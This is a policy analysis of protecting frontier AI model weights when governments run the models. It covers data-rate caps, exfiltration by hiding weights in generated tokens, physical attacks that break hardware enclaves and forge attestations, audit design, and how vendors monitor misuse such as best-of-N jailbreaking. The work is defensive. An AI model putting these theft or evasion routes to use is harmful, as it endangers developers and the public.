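The enclave's last defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. Even if every other measure fails, a thief would need a long time to copy out the weights because the file is very large. The draft sets no figure for the limit, but assumed numbers can show how it works.

Suppose the weights occupy two terabytes, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, they leave in

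1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

Over a connection limited to 1 megabit a second, they take

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days.

Text needs very little capacity by comparison. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token of English takes up about four bytes. A million answers a day of 1,000 tokens each come to

10⁶ × 1,000 × 4 × 8 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 370,000 bits a second,

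which is under half a megabit. If all the officials ask their questions in the same eight hours, the figure rises to 1.1 megabits and slightly exceeds the cap. Sending each token as an 18-bit number instead of spelling it out brings it back to about 0.63.

The 185 days are too comfortable, however. RAND advises planners to assume that a thief will take a compressed copy with only four bits for each weight, because such copies still work decently. Part of a model may be useful too. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the thief's options at 1 megabit a second look like this:

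| What the thief takes | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 TB | 185 days |
| A tenth of the size, RAND's suggested planning margin | 200 GB | 19 days |
| A four-bit copy | 500 GB | 46 days |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 125 GB | 12 days |

RAND's own example for SL4 is much stricter, at 5% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25,000 bits a second, which is enough for some 68,000 of the 1,000-token answers a day. A million answers a day add up to about 1.5 terabytes of text a year, nearly three-quarters of the size of the model.

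This may explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought caps were extremely useful and caused almost no disruption, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Either view can be right, depending on the traffic. A laboratory that needs 10,000 answers a day sends out less than 1% of the model's size in a year, so it can work under a very strict cap. A busy national service needs a much looser one, which mainly gives defenders a few weeks to notice a theft. Caps would protect much less if the model also produced pictures, audio or video, because these are much larger than text.

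A cap can also stop an operator from secretly repurposing its machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to the outside. The group can run a model that answers questions in text, but it cannot efficiently join other groups to train a large new model. Checking this setup requires access to the building but not to any code, which a secretive government might find easier to accept.

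### Ways around the cap

The simplest way around a cap is to carry the weights out. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. RAND's SL4 measures against this include removing or gluing up spare ports and banning phones and other devices near the machines, but at a sovereign site the developer has to rely on the operator's guards to search bags. The operator also controls repairs. A failed drive returned to its manufacturer may still hold part of the model, so the contract should require failed drives to be destroyed on site while the developer watches.

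The operator could also replace the device that enforces the cap or run a second cable around it, so the developer should supply the device, seal it and check the seals. These measures would not stop a government that sends in soldiers. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes both armed break-ins and military takeovers.

A cap also does not stop somebody from training an imitation on the model's answers. A million long answers a day make a large training set, and all of them leave the facility as legitimate traffic.

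A subtler thief could hide the weights inside ordinary answers. Language models usually choose each token at random from several likely ones, so whoever controls the server could steer those choices to encode data without making the text look odd. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes monitoring the traffic with a trusted checker that reruns requests and tests whether the model would have produced the answers that left the facility. The paper shows that such checks can put an upper bound on how much data a compromised server can hide. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem with statistical tests designed to stay reliable no matter how often someone looks at the running result.

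The checks and the cap strengthen each other. If a million answers leave the building each day, and assuming the checks limit hidden data to 1% of that traffic, smuggling out even the four-bit copy would take about 34 years.

The difficulty at a government site is deciding who runs the checker, which needs access to the weights, the requests and the answers. If the operator runs it, a dishonest operator can ignore the results. The developer already has the weights but would need to see what officials ask. An independent team with security clearance, working on the premises, is probably the best compromise, though it gives more people access to the model.

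### Venado

Few facilities are better suited to keeping weights than Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory where OpenAI's o3 runs on the Venado supercomputer. RAND's SL4 benchmark models its requirements for staff with direct access to weights on the Pentagon's reliability programme for people who work with nuclear weapons. Its SL5 benchmark requires protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence. Los Alamos guards bomb designs, so it has decades of practice at both ensuring that staff are reliable and protecting secrets.

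The computer fits the security recommendations less well than the building does. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that machines holding weights not be used for less secure work, and the SL5 draft forbids interactive coding near them, but scientists use a research supercomputer to run programs they have written. The conflict largely disappears if Los Alamos has set aside part of Venado for o3 and kept other work off it, but public accounts don't show whether it has. They also don't show whether anything limits the data leaving the machine, how many copies of the weights exist, or whether OpenAI may inspect the machine on site.

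Users at the two other laboratories that share Venado presumably reach the model over a long-distance link. For links between secure facilities, Thiergart and colleagues call for at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

The American government has little reason to steal a model it can buy, and it has legal ways to put pressure on a developer, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. At Los Alamos, a more likely thief is a cleared employee working for someone else. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade. The weights become less valuable to a thief as they age. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and a thief would gain far less from it now than from a current model.

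### The Abu Dhabi campus

G42 is building the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, and the partners announced in May 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. If that arrangement holds, American companies will administer the machines while an Emirati company provides the building. That is better for OpenAI than handing over the weights outright, but whoever provides the building can still influence the guards, the power supply and the maintenance crews.

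*The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by CSIS in early 2025, offers the best outside look at G42's security, but at a different site. Researchers from the Washington think tank toured a data centre that G42 runs with Microsoft, and the companies told them that its controls matched typical American commercial standards. The paper found no evidence to the contrary but questioned whether such controls would be enough against hostile states. RAND's security levels suggest they would not. A standard cloud provider's data centre meets RAND's SL2 requirement for guarded premises, but RAND doubts that standard cloud service can meet its SL4 requirements for storing weights. A guided tour is also much less thorough than an audit, and the Emirati embassy helped to arrange the trip.

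G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. CSIS cites a Wired article on years of covert hacking and surveillance by the Emirati government and the company DarkMatter, large parts of which G42 reportedly absorbed. RAND's warning about host states applies here. But G42 has a strong reason to behave well, because its supply of American chips depends on American trust. It told the researchers that it had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their staff had seen Huawei hardware being removed. CSIS was less sure that other Emirati technology companies were doing the same.

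American export licences give that trust some backing. According to CSIS, the US government reportedly approved shipments of Nvidia's H100 chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE in late 2024, after G42 cut its Chinese ties and tightened security. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 itself, provided it met security and reporting requirements. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, another American think tank, proposes also using licences to discourage Chinese components in AI data centres.

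The conditions Washington attaches to chip exports are mainly meant to control who gets the chips and the computing power, but they can also improve a facility's physical security, which helps protect the weights. If an operator breaks the conditions, Washington can refuse the next shipment. That would hurt a company with G42's ambitions, but it would not recover a model that had already been copied.

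Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, announced in April 2024, came with a separate agreement that the companies described as binding and backed by assurances to both governments. Its full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what it requires for model weights or who may inspect. A promise from G42 to Microsoft would not by itself give OpenAI any rights at the Stargate campus.

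Some OpenAI weights are almost certainly in the country already, because the company's food-import pilot runs on chips there. Public accounts do not identify the model or the building, so the model could be a small one or one of OpenAI's best. OpenAI may have good security reasons not to publish whether frontier weights are in the country, but it could tell an auditor in confidence.

### What an audit should do

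Auditors don't yet have a finished standard to work from. The American standards agency NIST published a draft in July, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which analyzes security gaps and makes some basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published in February, examined gaps in the existing standards and considered threats including hostile states and sophisticated insiders. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* is a scoping paper on foreign sites that sets out nine months of research still to do.

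An auditor can begin with the tests RAND recommends. At SL3, a highly skilled outside team gets the system's designs, its code and an employee's login, and tries to reach the weights. At SL4, a team starts at the server and looks for ways to get data out, while software inside the protected area keeps trying to contact the internet. For a sovereign site, the team could use a dummy file the same size as the model before the real weights arrive, so that neither side has to risk the model.

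The first visit should take place during construction, when inspectors can still see inside the walls. Later visits should be unannounced. The auditor tests the outbound cap by trying to exceed it, compares the list of approved administrators with the door records, and matches every drive's serial number to an inventory. Inspectors can also count the chips and install security cameras, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for checking compliance with treaties. They argue that physical access can often make up for verification technology that isn't ready yet.

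Few intelligence services will want a foreign company's cameras in their computer room. A cleared auditor from a third organisation could inspect the site and report only which tests it passed. The developer and the government should choose the auditor jointly, or the developer will again be relying on the government to certify itself.

Even a perfect inspection shows only what the site can prevent on that day, and it cannot rule out that someone copied the weights a month earlier. The choice of which model to deliver therefore matters more than any later audit.

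### Keeping the strongest models out

A developer can decide how much security each model needs and refuse to send it to any site that provides less. OpenAI has reserved the right to do this, and Google DeepMind's framework already recommends security levels for particular capabilities. If a site has one rating for protection against outsiders and another for protection against its own operator, the lower one should count. If a model needs SL4, and the site would stop foreign spies but not its operator, the developer should not send the model there unless it is willing to trust that operator with a copy.

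The government then has three realistic choices. It can accept an older or smaller model on its own machines, use the strongest model remotely in the developer's data centre for work that is not sensitive, or pay for a much more secure building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that SL5 sites for running finished models can be built today with proven technologies, including devices that let data flow in only one direction. In 2024 RAND had judged SL5 out of reach. The new design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next step is detailed design and prototyping, so a ministry is unlikely to have such a site soon.

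Refusing has a political downside. CSIS describes the UAE as one of the "swing states" between America and China, and some in Washington see access to American technology as a way to win such states over. A government that cannot get the best American model may buy from a less careful supplier. This is a good argument for offering something useful, but it does not make a weak site safer. A developer cannot undo a theft, but it can still deliver a withheld model next year, after the site has improved or the model has aged.

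A smaller model is not necessarily a safe substitute either. A thief could copy a 50-gigabyte model out through a 1-megabit-per-second cap in under five days, so the cap hardly protects it. The developer should send a smaller model only if its theft would do little harm.

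## Using hardware to keep the operator from reading the model

Guards, cameras and limits on outgoing data make it harder to remove a model from a building, but the operator still runs a machine that holds the weights in readable form. Confidential computing uses hardware to try to keep the operator from reading them. The processor sets aside part of the computer's memory and encrypts it with keys that the operating system never holds. The model runs inside this protected part, called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave. An administrator can still switch the machine off, but should be unable to read the enclave's contents or alter its program.

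*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, explains how to use hardware to keep an operator from reading an AI model. It gives design principles and does not describe how Anthropic runs Claude. One use it lists is installing a model on a customer's premises without sharing the model with the customer, which many sovereign deployments need.

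### One deployment, step by step

Suppose a developer supplies a model to a ministry that runs its own data centre, and the ministry's server can reach the developer over the internet.

The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its systems, and the ministry stores the encrypted file on ordinary disks. This protects the weights only if the encryption holds for as long as the model is worth stealing and nobody has left an unencrypted copy elsewhere, such as in a backup. The encryption has to last that long because a thief can copy the file today and wait for the key to leak.

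The ministry's server then starts an enclave containing a small program, the loader, which decrypts the weights and runs the model. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loader and signs it to produce the attestation. The developer also needs an attestation from the accelerators, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators the developer checks the processor's and accelerator's attestations together, and encryption protects data moving between the chips.

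At this point the developer is trusting the chip makers to have designed their products correctly and kept their signing keys secret. The developer can do little to check whether Nvidia has done so. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

An attestation identifies the program but cannot show that it is safe, so somebody has to read the loader's source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend opening the code to every party. Ideally, each party also compiles it independently and compares the result with the program in use. With sole control of compiling, the ministry could add a routine that copies the weights, or the developer could add one that records officials' questions.

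The server sends the attestation to the developer's key server. If the fingerprint matches an approved loader, the key server encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it back. Anyone who can edit the list of approved loaders can therefore get the model. If the developer finds a flaw in an old loader but forgets to remove that loader from the list, an attacker can start it, obtain the key and exploit the flaw.

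The location of the key server matters just as much. A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but the white paper warns that the company could use it to decrypt the weights. A key server on the developer's own machines avoids this but needs a network connection, which an air-gapped site does not have. Such a site would need either an on-site key server in hardware that the operator cannot open or a machine that arrives with the key already inside. For SL4 and SL5, RAND requires the key to stay inside the enclave from the moment it is created. The white paper notes that this is hard to build with some current enclaves because they cannot store a key while the power is off.

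Finally, the loader decrypts the weights inside the enclave and passes them to the accelerators, and the model begins to answer. A bug in the loader, or in any library it uses, could still leak the weights. The arrangement also assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that the design guards against the company hosting the machine as its software administrator, but assumes that the same company won't physically attack the chips. In this deployment the ministry hosts the machine, so the protection depends on the ministry not attacking the chips.

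### Weights, user data or both

The white paper treats keeping the weights secret and keeping users' data secret as independent goals. If the operator's systems decrypt each question before passing it to the enclave, the weights may be safe, but the operator can read the questions. If each user's device encrypts questions directly for the enclave, neither the operator nor the developer can read them, as long as the loader does not pass them on. This protects officials' privacy but also hides misuse from the developer.

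Google promises both kinds of protection for Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) connected, a product that runs its model in a customer's building. Google Cloud advertises protection for "model weights and prompt data in use" in its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. Google manages the software, while the customer buys, installs and maintains the server, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*.

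The server is a Dell machine with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 accelerators. According to Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, the customer gives Google the machine's service tag and disk identifiers, and a Google technician visits to install the software. Gemini then runs inside encrypted virtual machines, which Google checks continually over the internet. Google Cloud says that if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

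The customer's firewall must also let that connection carry management traffic, model downloads and traffic for a "recitation check service". Google promises that customers keep all their data on their premises, so a ministry should ask what this service sends. The only model Google lists for the product is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light model from 2025, which limits what Google would lose if a customer extracted it.

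In April 2026 Cirrascale, an American cloud company, announced a disconnected version of Gemini, supplied on a single server with no link to Google. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off. Any attempt to breach the protection shuts the server down and permanently marks it, and the server must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers who never allow a connection receive each new version of Gemini on a replacement server.

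These are a seller's claims about its own product. They also leave open how an isolated site would recover a model lost in a power cut. If the site stores an encrypted copy and a means of unlocking it, losing power does not remove the model from the site.

Google plans a third arrangement for Google Cloud Dedicated, its partner-run sovereign cloud. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that customers or local partners will be able to hold the master keys to their data outside Google's infrastructure, but that Google has not set a launch date for Gemini there. Because those keys protect the customer's data from Google and not Gemini's weights from the partner, a contract that promises "customer-held keys" still needs to specify who holds the key to the model.

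### An operator with physical access

The outside security firm CENSUS tested Intel's enclaves with Nvidia H100 accelerators on Google Cloud. Its *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* reports that the main guarantees worked as intended, though with weaknesses that needed attention. A ministry's server room is a harder test than a cloud company's own data centre because the people the developer wants to keep out can open the machine.

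In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, so chip makers do not promise to stop them. The draft also says that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the host processor's enclave to isolate their memory and verify their code. An attacker who defeats that enclave can therefore undermine the accelerators' protection too.

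In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three such attacks, which all work by attaching a device to a server's memory. SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave technologies, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

| Attack | Affected products | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | They extracted a signing key and forged attestations. |
| Battering RAM (September) | Intel SGX on the same generation, and AMD SEV-SNP | They extracted secrets from protected memory. |
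| TEE.fail (October) | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors, and Nvidia's confidential computing | They forged Intel attestations, extracted keys from an AMD enclave, and ran AI programs with no protection while passing Nvidia's check. |

TEE.fail matters most here because it affects recent servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could build the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. Earlier research had put the cost of this kind of attack at about $170,000. WireTap also cost under $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review of both attacks by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail.

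Google's GDC server uses fifth-generation Xeon processors, the generation on which Chuang and colleagues demonstrated their attack. They did not test Google's product, and Google may have added protections that it has not described, so their result does not prove that anyone can steal Gemini from the server. But the customer owns and maintains hardware of a kind that researchers have broken, so Google should have to show why the attack would not work on its server.

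The links between accelerators may be another weak point. Nvidia offers a Protected PCIe mode for servers with eight accelerators from its older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that this mode leaves traffic between accelerators unencrypted and that a physical attacker could compromise it, although suitable equipment may be hard to obtain. Google does not specify which mode its servers use. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation encrypts these links.

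A forged attestation would also defeat the cap on outgoing data discussed in the previous section, because an attacker who fools the key server needs to take out only the key. A typical key has 256 bits, and over a connection limited to 1 megabit a second it would leave in

256 ÷ 10⁶ ≈ 0.0003 seconds.

The operator already has the encrypted weights on its disks and can decrypt them anywhere.

### How the makers answered

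Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no update to existing processors could fix the encryption. The Ritual engineer notes that AMD also called the attacks out of scope and planned no firmware updates.

The makers have a reasonable case when the customer rents a machine from a large cloud company. Strangers cannot easily get into the company's data centres, and the enclave guards against hackers and dishonest administrators who work remotely. But Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This objection is decisive in a sovereign deployment, because the developer relies on the enclave to protect the model from the building's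 owner.

Nobody has fixed the underlying weakness in the hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) concludes that waiting for a robust fix is not realistic this year. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a design change. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server versions protect up to a terabyte. Large AI models need the larger capacity, so returning to the old design would not work for them.

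Newer products need the same scrutiny. *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026) describes Google's TPU 8tx, an accelerator system offering confidential inference and fine-tuning to regulated industries. It uses fifth-generation AMD EPYC processors from the Zen 5 family, which the TEE.fail attack affected. If its protection relies on AMD's enclave, a buyer should ask how Google will keep an operator away from the memory.

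### Four replies

**Guarded sites.** The simplest defence is to keep attackers away from the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, and the Ritual engineer argues that an attacker there would need help from several people, any of whom might reveal the attack. But an attestation doesn't show where a machine is, so *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends assessing the site separately. If the ministry employs the guards, they will also presumably let its own engineers in.

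**Tamper detection.** A machine could erase its keys when someone opens it. Driggers described a more limited server, which shuts down and marks itself after a breach of its confidential computing, but did not explain whether opening the case would trigger this. Ordinary attestation cannot replace a sensor on the case, because the machines in the TEE.fail experiments still had Intel's highest trust status. Google's customers are responsible for maintaining their own servers, so someone will eventually have a good reason to open one. A developer could require its own technician to be present during repairs and to seal the case afterwards. It should also pay an independent team to attack a sample machine before relying on any seller's description.

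Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to specific processors known to be in secure places. Some blockchain projects already do this, and Google's register of service tags might serve a similar purpose. Intel has designed a way for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a given processor, but the tools were not yet available when the Ritual engineer wrote. Under another scheme, Proof of Cloud, human witnesses go to confirm where the hardware is.

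Binding the key stops a thief elsewhere from posing as the ministry's server, but the ministry can still attack the server that the developer has approved. A statement signed by the operator is also weak evidence if the operator is the suspected thief, so a sovereign site needs a witness both sides trust.

**Short-lived keys.** The developer can require the server to renew its permission repeatedly, as Google does with its 30-minute limit, so that a stolen machine soon stops working. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when the model needs to load, and logging every release of a key, so that an unexpected request would stand out. But an operator that had extracted the machine's signing key might be able to keep passing the checks. Short-lived keys also don't help once somebody has decrypted the weights, because the weights don't expire.

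These measures work better together, but all of them become much weaker if the operator controls the building, the guards and the repairs. Dionna Glaze worked on making the software beneath Google's confidential machines more transparent, and has since moved to Apple. The Ritual engineer quotes Glaze as calling it a bad idea "to remove your host from the trust boundary". Glaze thinks the technology's real value is that it makes forcing a cloud company to hand over customers' data too expensive. That helps a ministry that rents computers from a foreign company, but it doesn't protect a developer whose model runs in the ministry's own building.

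### What researchers want to build

For *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the most important work in AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Confidential computing for model weights and other key components came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to rule out specific dangerous actions such as leaking the weights, came ninth.

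None of the three technical projects is among the six that the experts considered most cost-effective. Those six include cheaper work, such as a shared library of security guidance and specifications for expert attack teams. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such attack testing and helped to design the study, so the ranking of the attack-team specifications deserves some caution. Irregular has less obvious reason to favour a hardware module.

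The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets out more detailed requirements for accelerators. Each accelerator would control its own memory and verify its own programs, so that a compromised host processor could not expose the model. Weights would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt them. The chips would also encrypt all traffic between them and resist tampering wherever data must be unencrypted. Ascend-CC, a research design, already removes the developer's need to trust the host processor. However, commercial chips take years to develop, so AI developers need to press chipmakers for these features before the designs are final.

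For the high-security data centres discussed in the previous section, RAND would build minimal equipment rather than add protections to general-purpose servers. Devices with few functions are easier to prove correct, and RAND would use formal methods on the most critical parts.

### Which operators it is enough for

Today's hardware protections are probably enough when a large cloud company runs the model in its own guarded data centres. They protect the weights from hackers and most dishonest employees, and the company would risk its whole business if it organised a physical attack on the hardware to read a customer's model. The developer should still keep the key to the weights on its own machines.

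Whether confidential computing is enough is harder to judge when a national partner runs the servers. It protects the model from the partner's remote administrators, but not if the partner's management decides to extract it. It can be enough for a valuable commercial model if the servers are in a separate locked area, someone both sides trust controls access to that area, and nobody opens a machine without the developer present. Without those conditions, the developer should assume that the partner could extract the model if it was determined to.

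Hardware protection is not enough to secure a model whose theft would do serious harm if the government using it, especially an intelligence service, runs its own building. RAND's requirements for SL4 include an enclave that resists physical attack, and the mainstream server processors on sale today do not come with that guarantee. A model at an air-gapped site is even harder to protect because the developer cannot check the machine remotely or withhold a key from it.

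Such a government should still use confidential computing, because otherwise one administrator could copy the weights in an afternoon and claim it was a routine backup. With confidential computing, copying them requires opening a server and attaching equipment that has no innocent purpose, which is easier to forbid in a contract and easier for an inspector to find.

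## Monitoring use when the government's data is off limits

Hardware that hides a model from an operator can also hide officials' questions from everyone outside the ministry, and many governments buy a sovereign deployment mainly for that privacy. But nobody can detect misuse unless a person or a program reads the requests. A developer that promises a government complete privacy therefore gives up monitoring, unless the requests can be read inside the government's own systems.

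A classifier that checks each message as it arrives without storing it raises few objections. The dispute is about storage, because some misuse can be detected only by comparing many messages. One example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Stolen logins are another problem, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). A thief's requests come from a legitimate account, so a change in how that account is used may be the only clue.

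### Who reads the flagged requests

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage for what it calls covered models. These are Claude Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity, and Claude Fable, the same underlying model with extra safeguards. The rule also applied to customers of Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models from several developers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that these customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic, where people could review them. With every earlier Claude model, the data had stayed with AWS.

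In a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". By early September, AWS had removed from its terms the clause about transferring content to Anthropic, according to *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. AWS now stores the Fable traffic itself, and under the rules in its *Data retention*, its own staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires. The job of reading suspicious requests thus passed from Anthropic to AWS within a few months, and Anthropic receives none of the content.

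Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced on 1 September, customers will be able to keep the records of their use in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will search the records for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable with no records stored, and on Bedrock this exemption runs to the end of December 2026. Anthropic has waived, for several months, a measure that it describes as necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse. That may be a reasonable risk with a bank it knows well, but a ministry's negotiators will want the same exemption.

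OpenAI chose a different compromise, Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. This system also looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against an account. Anthropic's description of its own system does not mention Anthropic receiving such a signal.

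A government can also lose monitoring unintentionally. Customers who want OpenAI to store their API data outside the United States must first agree to special monitoring terms. For almost every region, including the UAE, those terms keep prompts and answers out of the logs that OpenAI uses to look for abuse, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI's classifiers still check each request individually, but the customer becomes responsible for making its users follow OpenAI's policies. A ministry that wanted only local storage may not realise that it has taken on this responsibility.

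### Claude in AWS AI Factories

Since 2 December 2026, customers have been able to run Claude in their own data centres. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that Claude would run in AWS AI Factories, which AWS builds and operates on a customer's site. The customer provides space and power, and can share the machines with organisations it trusts, such as the agencies in a national AI programme. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

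AWS is therefore the operator, even though somebody else owns the building. It relies on its own Nitro security hardware to provide "zero operator access", meaning its employees cannot read the data the machines are processing. AWS advertises that "no one, including AWS" can access a customer's sensitive workloads. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, describes the workloads as inaccessible to AWS and Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, looked for an independent test of zero operator access and found none, so for now buyers have to rely on AWS's own claims.

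Taken literally, these descriptions mean that nobody outside the customer could read a flagged request. But zero operator access on Bedrock, which delivers Claude inside an AI Factory, is "subject to" exceptions that depend on the model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

| Traffic on Bedrock | What AWS keeps | Who or what examines it later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |
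| Claude Fable | All requests and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated systems, and AWS staff if a classifier flags something |
| OpenAI's closed models | Flagged requests and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Images that may show child sexual abuse, with any model | AWS may keep the flagged image | AWS may review it and report it to the authorities |

Bedrock enforces the rule for Fable automatically. If a customer has set its account to keep no data, any request to Fable returns an error unless AWS has granted that customer an exemption.

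AWS wrote these rules for its own cloud, and it is unclear whether they apply unchanged on a customer's site. Anthropic's storage requirement covers "every platform where these models are offered", which should include an AI Factory. If it does, AWS staff may read flagged Fable requests there, and the claim that no one can access the workloads is too strong. If the companies have waived the requirement for AI Factories, nobody is looking for patterns across requests to one of Anthropic's most capable models. A government that wants Fable should get written confirmation of whether the requirement applies before it signs.

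Cornelißen reports that customers can get Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, but that access to Fable depends on their country. Wheatley's list of models does not include Mythos. This pattern would make sense if Anthropic were holding back the models that most need monitoring, though export rules could also explain it.

On Amazon Bedrock, the only safeguards certain to come with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are the refusals trained into the models. AWS says it "may" use automated abuse detection but doesn't commit to it. Anthropic cannot easily check whether AWS runs it, because developers have no access to the accounts where AWS hosts their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

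An AI Factory should nevertheless be easier to monitor than a disconnected site. AWS links each one to one of its ordinary cloud regions, so the factory can send alerts and receive new classifiers. Cornelißen notes that the customer and AWS also agree on the nationality and security clearance of the staff. AWS could therefore supply reviewers whom the government has already cleared. The customer and the two companies would have to negotiate whether those reviewers may read anything.

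### Claude on Google Cloud and in AWS GovCloud

Google Cloud's customers can choose whether Google or Anthropic runs Claude for them. In October 2026, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced a version that Anthropic manages, in addition to the existing "in-boundary" version that Google manages. In the Google-managed version, the stored records of covered models stay in Google's cloud. The Anthropic-managed version gives customers direct access to Anthropic's platform. Anthropic presumably holds the records for this version itself, as it does for Claude Platform on AWS, a similar service that Anthropic operates and that, according to AWS (2026), processes data outside AWS's security boundary.

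The Anthropic-managed version is better for detecting misuse. Anthropic knows its model's weaknesses and can compare traffic from different customers, so it could notice someone using stolen accounts at three ministries who might look harmless to each one. By default, no Anthropic staff can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Even so, most governments will probably prefer the in-boundary version, because one fewer company handles their data. A contract for "Claude on Google Cloud" should therefore specify which version the government is buying.

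AWS GovCloud is a separate part of AWS's cloud for American government work and other regulated customers. US citizens run it from within the United States, and AWS applies zero operator access there too. Fable 5.1 became available on 1 September, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026) confirms that the extra storage, review and access rules for covered models apply to it.

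Mythos 5.2 followed on 30 November, but only for public-sector security teams that Anthropic has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), an agency's account owner or administrator applies for the team through the company's Cyber Verification Program. An agency should find out whether the vetting covers each person or only the team.

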